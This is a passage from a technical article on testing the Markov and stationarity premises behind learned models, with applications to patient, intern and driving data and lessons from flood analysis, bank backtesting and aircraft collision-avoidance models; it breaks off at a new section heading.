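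Li, Shi and colleagues adapt this idea to reinforcement learning in *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. They compare estimates of the optimal Q-function instead of averages. For each state and action, this function gives the expected total future reward from taking that action now and the best available actions afterward. Later rewards count for less, so with a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward ten steps away counts for 35% of its full value.

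Their test works as follows:

1. Take each possible change point, except those near either end of the record.
2. Estimate the optimal Q-function from the data before that point, and again from the data after it.
3. Measure the difference between the two functions. One version averages it over the recorded states and actions, another takes the largest difference, and a third takes the largest difference after dividing by its standard error.
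4. Give less weight to change points near the ends, where one of the two estimates uses little data, and take the largest weighted difference.
5. Multiply each transition's prediction error by an independent random number and recalculate the statistic. Repeat this 2,000 times. The p-value is the share of these values that exceed the actual one.

A constant Q-function does not imply a constant transition law. Suppose the robot is rewarded only for deliveries and can pass the junction on either side in the same time. If the share of passages on the side where people stand rises from 10% to 50%, the Q-function stays the same, but a model of collisions learned from the old data is wrong. The Q-function can also change while the transition law stays constant, if the rewards change. Li and colleagues chose the Q-function because it determines the best policy, and they leave a test of the transition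 law to future research.

#### Rejection rates

In the main simulation by Li and colleagues, each trajectory had 100 steps, with one state variable and two actions chosen at random. Around step 50, either the rewards or the transition law changed, abruptly or gradually. Each data set had 25 or 100 trajectories. Li and colleagues applied the test at the 5% level to the last 25 steps, the last 30 and so on up to the last 75. The premise was true for stretches of up to 50 steps and false for longer ones.

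The researchers report that all three versions kept false rejections under control in every setting, but they ran only 100 simulations per setting, so a true rate of 8% or 9% could easily have gone unnoticed. Power rose with the number of trajectories and the number of steps from before the change. It was lower for gradual changes, most visibly when the test covered the last 55 steps. Those steps include only five from before the change, and the test skips possible change points near the ends, including the true one.

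Another simulation imitated a study of trainee doctors, with 100 subjects, 50 steps and four state variables. The transition law changed at step 25. When Li and colleagues tested all of the last 25 steps, the test rejected too often, even though the law was constant during them. The first few states after the change still reflected the old law and were far from the long-run distribution under the new one. When the test skipped the first five of the 25 steps, the false rejection rate was correct.

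The warehouse robot could cause the same problem, because it starts every morning at its charging dock. The theory behind the test allows the distribution of states to vary, but in this simulation 100 subjects were too few to prevent the problem.

Li and colleagues also used the test to decide which data to learn from. They simulated 200 subjects who continued to step 300, with a new change reversing the effect of the actions every 50 steps on average. Policies learned only from data since the latest detected change earned much more reward than policies learned from all the data, and about as much as policies learned with knowledge of the true change points. But a reversal is a far larger change than the drift in the robot's collision rate from 0.8% to 1.2%.

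### How the tests depend on one another

Li and colleagues assume that the recorded state has the Markov property, and they refer readers to the forward-backward test to check this. That test assumes a constant transition law. Shi acknowledges that this assumption can also fail and refers readers to tests of it, including the one by Li and colleagues.

Suppose all the robots on the loop move 0.1 meters per step in the first half of the record and 0.5 meters per step in the second. Within each half, the current position is enough to predict the next one. But learners trained on both halves together make the same errors as when half the robots were slow and half were fast, so nearly every product is again −0.04 and the forward-backward test rejects. An engineer may then add past positions to the state, although drift caused the rejection.

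A test can also reject too often. Li and colleagues multiply each prediction error by an independent random number, relying on the Markov property to ensure that the errors are uncorrelated over time. If a hidden wet floor makes errors cluster, the true variance is larger than the test assumes. In a simple comparison of two averages at the 5% level, if the true variance is four times the assumed one, the test rejects about 33% of the time when nothing has changed.

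Drift tends to make the Markov test reject as well as the drift test. If both tests reject, the operators therefore can't tell which premise is false. If neither rejects, they have some evidence for both premises. But the error rates from the simulations don't apply if one of the premises is false.

The forward-backward test also needs a fixed behavior policy: whoever controls the system must choose actions by an unchanging rule based only on the current state. Staff who drive cautiously for ten steps after a near miss break this condition if the log does not record near misses. The forward errors still average zero if the forward learner is exactly right, but an accurate backward learner can no longer make up for an inaccurate forward one. The test by Li and colleagues allows the rule to change over time.

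Both tests also assume some form of mixing. For long trajectories, the forward-backward test requires the influence of the starting state to fade exponentially. The test by Li and colleagues has a similar requirement for the influence of past states. In its main form, the forward-backward test also assumes that the states form a stationary process. Shi and colleagues show that the test remains valid without this assumption if the backward learner is accurate enough on average over time, but the transition law must still be constant.

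Even the classical CUSUM test for a change in mean has a premise of this kind. It sets its threshold from a single estimate of the noise in the whole record, which requires the autocovariances (the variance of the readings and the covariance between readings a given number of steps apart) to stay constant. If the robot's speed sensor becomes noisier over the year, the threshold can be wrong even though the mean speed has not changed.

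### Tests that allow for change

Wieck-Sosa, Haddad and Ramdas (2025) try to weaken the assumption of stationarity. In *The Dynamic Generalized Covariance Measure for Conditional Independence Testing*, they present what they describe as the first conditional independence test for a single series that is both nonstationary and nonlinear. They predict X from Z and Y from Z, as Shah and Peters do, but let both prediction rules change over time. They add up the products of the errors in time order and take the largest value of the running total. The test can therefore detect a dependence that exists for only part of the record, even if a later one of the opposite sign would cancel it in the overall total. They set the threshold using simulated normal variables whose variances also change over time.

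For the robots that speed up halfway, a rule that adapts would predict steps of 0.1 meters early in the record and 0.5 meters later. Its errors would almost vanish except around the change, and the false sign of memory would almost vanish too.

Wieck-Sosa and colleagues simulated series of 250 to 1,000 steps in which both the relationships and the noise changed smoothly. At the 5% level, their test kept to the intended false rejection rate even in fairly short series, and its power rose with longer series and stronger dependence. The original generalized covariance measure and another test designed for independent data did not keep to the intended rate. This supports the worry that drift can look like dependence but does not prove it, because the simulated noise was also correlated over time, and those tests do not allow for that either. Each setting had only 100 runs.

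The new test still requires the total amount of change in the system to be small relative to the length of the record, because the prediction rule for a given time has to come largely from data recorded around that time. The influence of past events must also fade, but it can fade more slowly than exponentially. Like the original measure, the test detects only dependence that appears as a covariance between the errors. The simulations used three separate series for X, Y and Z, so they do not show how well the method would detect memory in the successive states of one system.

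*Inference for Functional Data under Markov Constraints* (Naepels and Panaretos, 2026) uses many repetitions instead. In functional data, each observation is a whole curve, such as a robot's battery voltage over one shift. With a hundred shifts, the operators can compare the voltages at 9:00, noon and 17:00 across shifts without assuming that the voltage behaves the same way in the morning as in the afternoon.

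Their test is mainly for Gaussian processes, in which the values at any set of times have a joint normal distribution. Such a process has the Markov property if and only if its correlations multiply. If the correlation is 0.8 between 9:00 and noon and 0.5 between noon and 17:00, it must be 0.4 between 9:00 and 17:00. Suppose it is 0.6 instead. The partial correlation between the first and last voltages, after removing what the noon voltage predicts about each, is then

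(0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.5²)) ≈ 0.38.

With 100 shifts, this is about four standard errors from zero, so the operators can reject the Markov property.

For a curve with 20 readings, checking every combination of three time points would take 1,140 comparisons. Naepels and Panaretos prove that comparing the first and last readings given each reading in between is enough, which takes 18. Their theorem requires continuous curves and excludes processes in which one part of the curve determines another exactly, or in which the recent past predicts the next value almost perfectly. The test statistic is the largest of the partial correlations after a standard transformation.

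One simulation measured the test's power by smoothing the covariance of Brownian motion, a random path with the Markov property, so that nearby values depended on each other in a way that violates the property. The test rarely rejected the property under very little smoothing, and rejected it more often as the smoothing increased. The low power under very little smoothing is not a serious fault, because smoothing over less than the gap between readings barely changes the recorded values.

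Using the first and last readings could cause the test to miss memory in a system whose correlations decay quickly. If correlations halve at each step, the correlation between the first and twentieth readings is only about two in a million. Memory in the middle of the shift would then barely affect the partial correlations, and a hundred shifts would be too few to detect it. The operators would have to apply the test to short stretches instead.

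This method also requires every shift to follow the same law, independently of the others, although the law may change during a shift. If the batteries age over the hundred shifts, the test pools curves from different laws, much as the forward-backward test did with the robots that sped up.

The table summarizes the main assumptions of each test.

| Test | What it tests | Assumptions about change over time | Other main assumptions |
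|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-backward test (Shi and colleagues) | Markov property | Constant transition law and behavior policy; in the main form, a stationary process | Accurate learners; for long trajectories, exponential forgetting of the starting state |
| CUSUM-type test (Li and colleagues) | Constant optimal Q-function | None about the behavior policy, which may change | Markov property; exponential forgetting; smooth transition law and rewards; one clearly best action in each state |
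| Classical CUSUM test | Constant mean | Constant autocovariances | Dependence that fades fast enough |
| Dynamic generalized covariance measure (Wieck-Sosa and colleagues) | Conditional independence at all times | Limited total change | Accurate time-varying predictions; dependence that fades fast enough |
| Test for functional data (Naepels and Panaretos) | Markov property within a curve | Same law for every curve, though it may vary within a curve | Independent curves; in the main form, a Gaussian process |

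## Tests applied to patients, trainee doctors and drivers

Researchers have applied tests of the Markov property and of stationarity to data on patients with diabetes, first-year trainee doctors, and cars following one another on public roads. Unlike in a simulation, nobody knows whether the premise is true of these data, so researchers have only a p-value and their own rule for what to conclude from it.

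### Blood glucose

The OhioT1DM record covers six patients with type 1 diabetes over eight weeks. Shi and colleagues divided it into hourly steps and used 1,100 hours per patient. The state consists of average blood glucose, carbohydrates eaten and intensity of exercise, and the action is the insulin dose. As in their simulations, they applied the forward-backward test at the 1% level and added hours of history until the test no longer rejected the Markov assumption. The p-values for orders one to four were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068, so they concluded that the system has Markov order four.

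The p-values for one to three hours are strong evidence that those histories leave something out. The p-value of 0.068 for four hours is weak evidence that four hours are also too few, since a value this low would occur about 7% of the time if they were enough. At the 10% level, the test would have rejected order four and the search would have continued.

In *Testing for the Markov Property in Time Series*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2023) later ran three tests on the same patients, using histories of up to 12 hours. The table shows the order each test selects at three common significance levels.

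| Test | p-values for orders 1 to 4 | 1% level | 5% level | 10% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-backward, original analysis | 0, 0, 0.001, 0.068 | 4 | 4 | More than 4 |
| Forward-backward, repeated by Zhou and colleagues | 0, 0.001, 0.003, 0.097 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Neural-network version by Zhou and colleagues | 0, 0.010, 0.030, 0.240 | 2 or 3, depending on rounding | 4 | 4 |
| Chen and Hong | 0, 0.225, 0.036, 0.001 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

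Chen and Hong's test gives contradictory results here. It accepts two hours of history as enough but firmly rejects four, even though four hours must be enough if two are.

The forward-backward test may also overstate the order. Zhou and colleagues adapted it to single series and simulated a process of order three. With 1,500 steps, the test rejected order three in 93% of the series and order four in only 5%, so it usually selected four. The original version may not have this problem with data from six patients, since it made false rejections at about the right rate in simulations of 10 to 20 patients. But those simulations are not independent evidence for order four, because Shi and colleagues gave their simulated patients a four-hour memory based on the test's finding of order four.

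A rejection could also come from differences between patients, because the test treats the six patients as independent copies of one system. If they respond differently to insulin, the test can reject for the same reason it did with the mixture of slow and fast robots, even if each patient's current readings are enough to predict that patient's next ones. A longer history would then improve predictions mainly by showing which kind of patient it came from.

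Shi and colleagues also compared treatment policies that used different lengths of patient history. They split the six patients into two groups of three in all 20 possible ways, learned a policy for each history length from one group, and estimated its value on the other. Four hours of history gave the best value, −52.6, followed by eight hours at −54.9. Two hours scored −57.5 and three hours −63.8. A third hour of history should not make a policy six points worse, so differences of this size are probably noise, and four hours led eight by only 2.3 points.

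### Trainee doctors

In the 2018 Intern Health Study, an app sent activity suggestions to medical interns with a probability of one quarter each week for 26 weeks, and wearable devices counted their steps. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* reports an analysis of interns in three specialties. The researchers searched the first 22 weeks for changes in the optimal Q-function and learned a policy from the data since the latest change. They then used the last four weeks to estimate how many steps a day this policy would produce, compared with a policy learned from all 22 weeks.

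| Specialty | Interns | Changes found | Data used | Difference in estimated steps per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency medicine | 141 | At least one | Last 6 weeks | +129 or +168 |
| Pediatrics | 211 | At least two | Last 5 weeks | −42 or −112 |
| Family practice | 125 | None | All 22 weeks | 0 |

The two figures in each row are for discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95. The paper's introduction reports an average benefit of about 100 extra steps a day in some specialties. That fairly describes emergency medicine, where the gain is about 2%, but the average gain across all 477 interns is about 19 steps a day with a discount factor of 0.9 and less than one step with 0.95. All of these are estimates from data collected under the random schedule, since no intern followed either policy.

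In pediatrics, the researchers attribute the loss to discarding older data that were still useful. The p-values fell and then rose again as the test went further back in time, which suggests that the system changed and later returned to something like its earlier behavior. The same trade-off would apply to a safety guarantee, because its confidence intervals would be about twice as wide with 5 weeks of data instead of 22.

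The paper's text accurately describes the family practice data as compatible with stationarity, but its table of results lists the number of changes as zero. Most of the p-values for family practice were close to 1, partly because of the method. The researchers ran each test with 20 random seeds and combined the p-values by a cautious rule. In their simulations, this rule multiplied the 10th percentile of the p-values by ten and capped the result at 1, so 20 p-values of 0.1 would combine to 1.

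The test also examines only the optimal Q-function, not the transition law. *Doubly Inhomogeneous Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2022) tests the transition law itself by checking whether two models, one fitted to the data before a possible change and one to the data after, explain the data much better than a single model. The method also sorts people into groups that may change at different times. Hu and colleagues tried it on 150 simulated interns in three groups over 26 weeks. When the messages had a strong effect on later behavior, the method nearly always found the right groups and dates. When the effect was weak, its estimate of the time since the latest change was off by about 20% on average, and it often put interns in the wrong group. Hu and colleagues note that if the number of weeks is fixed, adding interns will not generally eliminate the grouping errors.

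### Automated and human drivers

*Assessing Markov Property in Driving Behaviors* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) applies the neural-network test by Zhou and colleagues to individual trajectories of one car following another. The state consists of the two cars' speeds and the gap between them. The researchers tested orders from 1 to 10 and assigned each trajectory the lowest order that the test did not reject. The trajectories come from the self-driving fleet of the ride-hailing company Lyft and from a university transport laboratory's experiments on roads in Tampa, Florida.

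| Data | Following car | Trajectories | Mean length | Order 1 at the 1% level | Order 1 at the 5% level | Mean order (1% level, 5% level) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft | Automated | 21 | 77.5 s | 81% | 71% | 1.48, 1.81 |
| Lyft | Human-driven | 134 | 96.8 s | 67% | 60% | 1.49, 2.11 |
| Tampa | Automated | 54 | 120 s | 54% | 33% | 1.74, 2.63 |
| Tampa | Human-driven | 61 | 120 s | 31% | 25% | 3.18, 4.13 |

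Li, Meng and colleagues conclude that automated cars have "stronger Markov properties" and that human drivers draw on more of the past. All four differences in the shares are in that direction, but three are within about 1.3 standard errors of zero. The fourth, in the Tampa data at the 1% level, is about 2.4 standard errors from zero. The difference in mean order is also significant in the Tampa data but not in the Lyft data. These calculations treat the trajectories as independent, but the 115 Tampa trajectories are two-minute slices of longer drives by the same four cars, two automated and two human-driven, following a lead car. Differences between individual drivers could easily account for the Tampa result.

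Trajectory length could explain part of the difference in the Lyft data. The automated cars' trajectories are a fifth shorter, so the test has less power and order 1 is more likely to pass. In Tampa all trajectories have the same length, so length cannot explain the difference there. Differences in length between the two datasets may help explain why far fewer cars of both kinds passed in Tampa than in the Lyft data, although the roads and instruments also differed.

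All the trajectories are short for this test. The paper gives both a sampling rate of 10 Hz and an interval of one second between data points, which are inconsistent. It reports orders in whole seconds, which fits the one-second interval. At that interval, an average automated trajectory in the Lyft data has about 78 points. The shortest series that Zhou and colleagues simulated had 500 points, and even then, when the true order was three, the test rejected order two only 26% of the time in one model and 16% in another. Passing the test with 78 points is therefore very little evidence that the accepted order is correct.

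Sensor noise can make a process appear to have memory. If a car's true speed has the Markov property but each reading contains an error, earlier readings help estimate the true speed and therefore predict the next reading. In the Lyft data, the fleet's cars observed human-driven cars from outside, with cameras, radar and laser scanners, so the errors probably differ between fleet cars and human-driven cars. Other researchers then smoothed the trajectories, which mixes readings from different times and can also add or hide memory.

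In Tampa every car carried the same model of GPS receiver, so noise is a less likely explanation for the difference between automated and human-driven cars. But the researchers calculated speeds from successive positions, so an error in one position raises one speed and lowers the next. If the errors are independent and match the receiver's stated accuracy of 0.26 meters, the speeds would be off by about 0.37 meters per second. Such errors matter more when the true speed hardly varies. Both kinds of car had higher orders when cruising than when the leading car kept speeding up and slowing down. At the 1% level, the orders were 2.47 against 1.47 for automated cars and 4.00 against 2.78 for human-driven ones. Li, Meng and colleagues suggest that drivers rely more on the present moment when conditions change quickly, but noise would produce the same pattern.

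The leading car's speed is part of the state, so any memory in the leading driver's behavior raises the order, just as memory in the following driver's behavior does. In Tampa, the first driver had instructions to speed up and slow down regularly.

### What a test that does not reject can support

All three analyses treat a premise as true because a test did not reject it. The driving study explicitly states the rule that a trajectory has the Markov property if the p-value is above the significance level. It describes 1% as the easier threshold to meet. Under this rule, a researcher can make more cars pass by lowering the significance level or recording for a shorter time.

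The psychologist Jacob Cohen warned against this in 1988. Mayo's post *Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null* quotes him as saying that it is "always strictly invalid" to conclude there is no difference because a test failed to reject. Cohen thought researchers usually mean that the difference is negligible, which is a claim they can support. To do so, they choose in advance the largest difference they would consider negligible, then collect enough data for the test to have high power to detect a difference of that size. If the test does not reject, they may conclude that the difference is no larger than that.

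Mayo explains that when a test does not reject, one can still work out after the data are collected which departure it had high power to detect, and conclude that the true departure is smaller. Her example is a test of whether a mean is at most 12, with a standard error of 0.2. The test rejects if the observed mean exceeds 12.4, and it has 84% power if the true mean is 12.6. A result below 12.4 supports the claim that the mean is below 12.6, with a 16% risk of error. It does not support a mean of 12, because an observed mean of 12.35, for example, would not lead to rejection but is closer to 12.6 than to 12.

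The robot's operators can apply this to their drift test, which compares two halves of 5,000 visits each. With a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, the test has 95% power against a change of about 0.72 points. If it does not reject the hypothesis of no change, they can report that the average rate changed by less than 0.72 points between the halves. The drift from 0.8% to 1.2% would be compatible with that claim, so they cannot report that the rate stayed the same.

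The operators can learn more by using the observed difference, not just the fact that the test did not reject. An *equivalence test* does this by reversing the roles of the hypotheses. The null is now that the rate changed by at least some margin, and the operators must reject it to use the premise. They reject it at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin. If each half contains 50 collisions, that interval runs from −0.33 to +0.33 points, so the record would pass with a margin of 0.4 points but not with 0.3.

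After this reversal, a premise fails the test when data are scarce, because a short record gives an interval too wide to fit inside the margin. The level of the test now limits the risk of accepting a premise that is false by more than the margin.

### Putting the margin into the guarantee

A margin is useful only if the verifier's calculation allows for it. If the verifier uses a constant rate because the drift test passed, its calculation still depends on there being no drift at all, which no test supported.

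Suppose the safety specification allows at most a 15% chance of a collision in a delivery with ten passages through the junction. This requires a collision rate of at most 1.61% per passage. The upper end of the confidence interval for the average rate over the record is 1.29%, which is 0.32 percentage points below that limit. If the rate changed between two equal halves of the record, the rate in the second half differs from the average by half the change. The operators can therefore tolerate a change of at most 0.64 points, which is the margin they should test.

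The ordinary test is not good enough, because it has 95% power only against changes of 0.72 points or more. An equivalence test with a margin of 0.64 would pass about 88% of the time if the rate had not changed. If it passes, the verifier uses 1.61% instead of 1.29%, and the worst case for a delivery rises from 12% to 15%. The certificate's confidence also falls from 99% to at least 94%, because the interval has a 1% chance of missing the true average and the equivalence test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing.

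The margin covers the difference between the averages of the two halves, but not a sharp rise in the last few hundred visits or a change after the recording ends, which needs a separate allowance.

For memory, the margin must instead limit how far any earlier history can shift the probabilities for the next step. If the collision probability stays below 1.61% whatever happened before, the ten-passage calculation is valid even without the Markov property. For a whole model, such a limit could supply the ε in Dalrymple and colleagues' lower bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ on the probability of staying safe for n steps. With ε at half a percentage point, the bound is 95% for ten steps but less than 1% for a thousand. To keep it at 99% for a thousand steps, ε must be about one in 100,000. The operators would need about four billion visits to have a 90% chance of showing, with an equivalence test, that two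 routes to the junction differ in collision rate by no more than this ε.

The Markov tests used on patients and drivers do not produce such a limit. Their statistic is the largest of many average products of prediction errors, which cannot be simply converted to a shift in transition probabilities. Researchers could use simulations to estimate how large an effect the tests would reliably detect. For the diabetes record, they could simulate six patients over 1,100 hours, add an effect of glucose five hours earlier, and strengthen it until the test rejects a fourth-order Markov model in 95% of the simulations. A p-value above the chosen significance level in the real data would then support the claim that any such effect in the real patients is weaker than the simulated one.

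This claim would cover only a five-hour effect of the simulated form. Freedman's argument implies that no margin can cover every kind of dependence. The operators have to name the departures for which they have established a margin and find other grounds for ruling out the rest.

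## Long-used models in flood protection, banking and aviation

Bridge designers, bank supervisors and aviation authorities have relied for decades on models learned from records. They could not wait for tests to settle whether the models' premises were true, so each field developed its own rules for when to trust a model and what to do if it looks wrong.

### Floods

Engineers often design a bridge for the "100-year flood", the flow that a river has a 1% chance of exceeding in any year. They estimate that flow by fitting a probability distribution to the highest flow of each recorded year. According to *Nonstationary Flood Frequency Analysis Using Regression in the North-Central United States*, a recent U.S. Geological Survey (USGS) report, the main premise of this method is that statistical properties of these annual peaks, such as their mean, variance and skew, do not change over time.

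Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008), in *Stationarity is dead*, argued that water managers could no longer rely on this premise. They describe stationarity as the idea that natural systems "fluctuate within an unchanging envelope of variability". Their definition allows probabilities to follow a yearly cycle, so regular spring floods are consistent with stationarity, but a lasting change in climate can violate it. They noted that the world was spending over half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure that planners expected to last for decades.

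Harry Lins and Timothy Cohn replied in *Stationarity: Wanted Dead or Alive?* (2011). River flows can stay unusually high or low for many years and then return, so natural variation can look like a trend. Lins and Cohn argued that when scientists understand this long-term behavior so poorly, a simple model with known flaws may be preferable to a sophisticated one that may not match reality. Alberto Montanari and Demetris Koutsoyiannis went further in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards: Stationarity Is Immortal!* (2014). They argued that even a model with changing parameters needs a random component that stays the same, and that adding change without good reason can make predictions worse.

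Richard Vogel, Ana Rosner and Paul Kirshen objected in 2013 that the thousands of studies testing environmental records for trends had concentrated on the hypothesis of no trend and given little attention to the chance of missing a real one. A false alarm leads a society to pay for protection it does not need, while a missed trend leaves it unprepared.

Suppose a river's typical annual peak grows by 0.5% a year, and the natural logarithms of the peaks scatter around this trend with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 50 years of independent peaks, a trend test at the 5% level detects the growth only about 17% of the time. Detecting it 95% of the time would take nearly 120 years of peaks. If engineers find no trend in the 50-year record and design a bridge for the flood they estimate has a 1% chance of being exceeded each year, the bridge has more than an 80% chance of meeting a larger flood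 in its first 50 years. Without the trend, the chance would be 39%.

The engineers could include a trend in the model whether or not the test detects one, but 50 peaks also give a poor estimate of its size. By the middle of the bridge's life, the 95% range for the typical annual peak would run from about 39% below the estimate to 65% above it. Assuming no trend would narrow the range to between about 13% below and 15% above the estimate, but might center it on the wrong value. The record in this example is too short either to detect the trend or to measure it well, which supports both Vogel's worry and Montanari and Koutsoyiannis's. The kind of persistence Lins and Cohn describe would make detection and measurement harder.

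#### The American rule

Agencies in the United States still need to make a decision, and they want different offices to reach the same one. *Guidelines for determining flood flow frequency* (England, Cohn and colleagues, 2018), known as Bulletin 17C, sets out the standard method for federal planning. Timothy Cohn also defended stationarity against Milly and colleagues. A 2017 USGS memorandum requires the agency's analysts to use the guidelines.

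Bulletin 17C excludes watersheds where reservoirs, changes in the watershed or "hydrologic nonstationarities" appreciably alter flood flows. According to *Flood-frequency analysis in the Midwest* (2023), its method assumes that flood peaks on the remaining rivers have a constant mean, variance and skew, and that the recorded peaks are a representative sample of future floods.

An engineer therefore has to decide whether a river is stationary before using the method, but the record may not help much. The guidelines accept records as short as ten years if the engineer can supplement them, for example with regional information. In ten years of data, a trend test would detect the growth in the example about 5% of the time, no more often than it would falsely detect a trend in a river without one. If scientific evidence is strong enough to quantify a change in flood risk, the guidelines advise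 engineers to include it and justify their method, so in practice the burden of proof is on whoever believes that floods are changing.

That is a defensible way to keep estimates consistent, but a short record makes the premise harder to reject, as in the driving study. England and colleagues expected to revise the methods as experience accumulated and new techniques passed testing. The recent USGS report on the north-central states still refers to Bulletin 17C as the standard guidelines, although it notes that researchers have questioned stationarity for decades. In England, by contrast, the Environment Agency's *Development of interim national guidance on non-stationary fluvial flood frequency estimation* gives practitioners a step-by-step method for analyzing floods whose probabilities change.

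### Bank losses

Banks must hold capital against trading losses, and supervisors let some banks calculate the amount with their own models. The model estimates a *value at risk*, a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days. A day with a larger loss is called an *exception*.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) established a test for these models. Every quarter, the bank counts its exceptions over the last 12 months, or about 250 trading days. An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. Up to four exceptions put the bank in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone.

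This test checks the model's predictions, not its premises. An exception counts whether it comes from a change in the market, a dependence the model left out or an error in the bank's software. The Committee also published the test's error rates, given below as the chances of landing in each zone.

| True share of days with an exception | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
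| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A bank whose losses exceed the limit on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, therefore has a 44% chance of a green result. The Committee nevertheless writes that accepting green results carries "only a small chance of erroneously accepting an inaccurate model". That is true of a model with exceptions on 4% or 5% of days, but not of one with exceptions on 2%.

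The Committee considers such differences important. If daily results follow a bell curve, a limit that losses exceed on 3% of days lies 1.88 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 2.33 for the correct 1% limit, so the bank understates its value at risk by about 19%. If losses exceed the limit on 2% of days, the bank understates it by about 12%.

#### Penalties instead of power

The Committee acknowledged that no single threshold could make it rare both to reject accurate models and to accept inaccurate ones, so it chose three zones with graduated penalties. The capital requirement multiplies the value at risk by at least three. Five exceptions raise the multiplier to 3.4, nine raise it to 3.85, and ten or more raise it to 4. In the yellow zone, the Committee explicitly places the burden of proof on the bank, and the supervisor applies the increase unless the bank can show that it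 is unwarranted.

If results follow a bell curve and supervisors always apply the increases, the penalties correct most of the error on average, even though the test often fails to identify an individual inaccurate model. A bank with an accurate model has an average multiplier of about 3.05. A bank with exceptions on 2% of days has an average multiplier of about 3.32, but applies it to a value at risk that is 12% too low, so on average it holds about 4% less capital than it would with an accurate model. With exceptions on 5% of days, the model understates risk by 29%, but the capital shortfall is only about 9%.

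The calculation assumes, as the Committee states, that exceptions on different days are independent. This is often false in markets, because large price movements tend to cluster. If the volatility of a bank's results suddenly doubles and its model does not adjust, losses will exceed the old limit on about 12% of days, so the bank can expect ten exceptions in about four months. The backtest will then detect the problem easily, but only after the losses have happened, and the previous year's green result gave no indication of them.

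#### The crisis of 2007 and 2008

James O'Brien and Paweł Szerszeń, economists at the Federal Reserve, studied the value-at-risk figures of several large American banks from before and during the financial crisis. Before the crisis, the figures were very conservative, and losses exceeded them less often than expected. During the crisis, losses exceeded them too often and in clusters. Models that could not adjust quickly to a new regime had therefore still produced years of good results.

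The Basel Committee had anticipated such a change in its 1996 framework, noting that no value-at-risk model is immune to shifts in market behavior because all of them use past behavior to measure future risk. If a major regime shift caused ten exceptions at once, the supervisor could, in extraordinary circumstances, ask the bank to update its model quickly instead of raising its capital multiplier. The Committee reasoned that ten exceptions with one cause are weaker evidence of a bad model than ten with separate causes. This reasoning is sensible for judging the bank's modelers, but the bank needs the capital just as much whether its model was badly built or the market changed.

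After the crisis, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision added a capital requirement based on a period of severe market stress, so that a calm recent year would no longer determine the whole amount. It has since marked the 1996 document as superseded, but backtesting continues. The Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, in force since January 2022, also covers backtesting of individual trading desks. Testing desks separately can reveal one whose losses are offset by other desks' profits.

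### Aircraft encounters

Large airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS II, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. It chooses its advice by fixed rules. A newer system, ACAS Xa, looks up its advice in tables that engineers compute in advance by optimizing against a probabilistic model of how aircraft move.

Engineers cannot evaluate either system on real collisions alone, because there are too few. Dean, del Hierro Mosteiro and colleagues (2022), in *Description of Collision Avoidance Fast-time Evaluator (CAFE) Revised Encounter Model for Europe*, estimate that detecting a change of a fraction of a percent in the risk ratio would take about 1,000 mid-air collisions. The risk ratio compares collision risk with and without the system. Engineers therefore fit an encounter model to radar records and use it to simulate millions of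 close encounters.

Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) built such a model for the United States in *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System*. It covers encounters in which at least one aircraft is likely to be in contact with air traffic control. They selected 411,867 encounters from nine months of data from more than 120 radars. The model first samples the situation when the aircraft are closest, including the distance between them and the angle at which they approach. It then uses a Markov process to change each aircraft's climb rate and turn rate from one second to the next. Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009) used the model in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* to assess a new version of TCAS.

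#### Checking the Markov premise

In this model, the time an aircraft has spent climbing does not affect when it stops. But real pilots often level off at an altitude that air traffic control has assigned. The American model's second-by-second changes depend on the current climb and turn rates and on a broad altitude layer, which does not indicate where a climb should end.

Dean and colleagues kept the basic design for their European model but added the aircraft's distance from the nearest standard altitude, so that simulated aircraft tend to slow their climb as they approach it. This only partly worked. When they compared about 50,000 simulated encounters with over 4,000 real ones, the simulated aircraft still leveled off too rarely, which matters because leveling off is a frequent cause of collision-avoidance advice.

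Kochenderfer and colleagues validated their model by comparing simulated encounters with recorded ones on features they had not built into it. Aircraft crossed each other's altitude in 12.46% of the encounters in the radar data and 11.42% of 10,000 simulated encounters. They approached each other very slowly in 0.34% of the recorded encounters and 0.56% of the simulated ones. Kochenderfer and colleagues considered the match close enough for the model to be realistic. Each difference is about three standard errors or more, so a strict test would reject the hypothesis that the model is exactly right.

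The validation did not specify how large an error would be acceptable, which depends on how much the error changes the safety result. Suppose a collision-avoidance system fails in 10% of crossing encounters and 2% of other encounters. Its overall failure rate would be 3.00% with the recorded share of crossings and 2.91% with the simulated share. The error would hardly matter unless the system were much worse at handling crossings than in this example.

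A more direct test of the Markov property would have been hard to interpret because the radars measured positions only every 5 to 12 seconds, while the model has steps of one second. Kochenderfer and colleagues smoothed the tracks and interpolated positions for the missing seconds, which gave them about 20 million transitions. A 50-second encounter contains only about four to ten actual measurements of each aircraft. As with the driving data, any memory found in a test could come from the smoothing.

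They also checked whether they had enough data. By the end, additional encounters changed the model's probabilities by less than 0.0001, which is good evidence that the estimates had settled for the chosen variables, but not that those variables contain all the relevant history.

#### When the airspace changes

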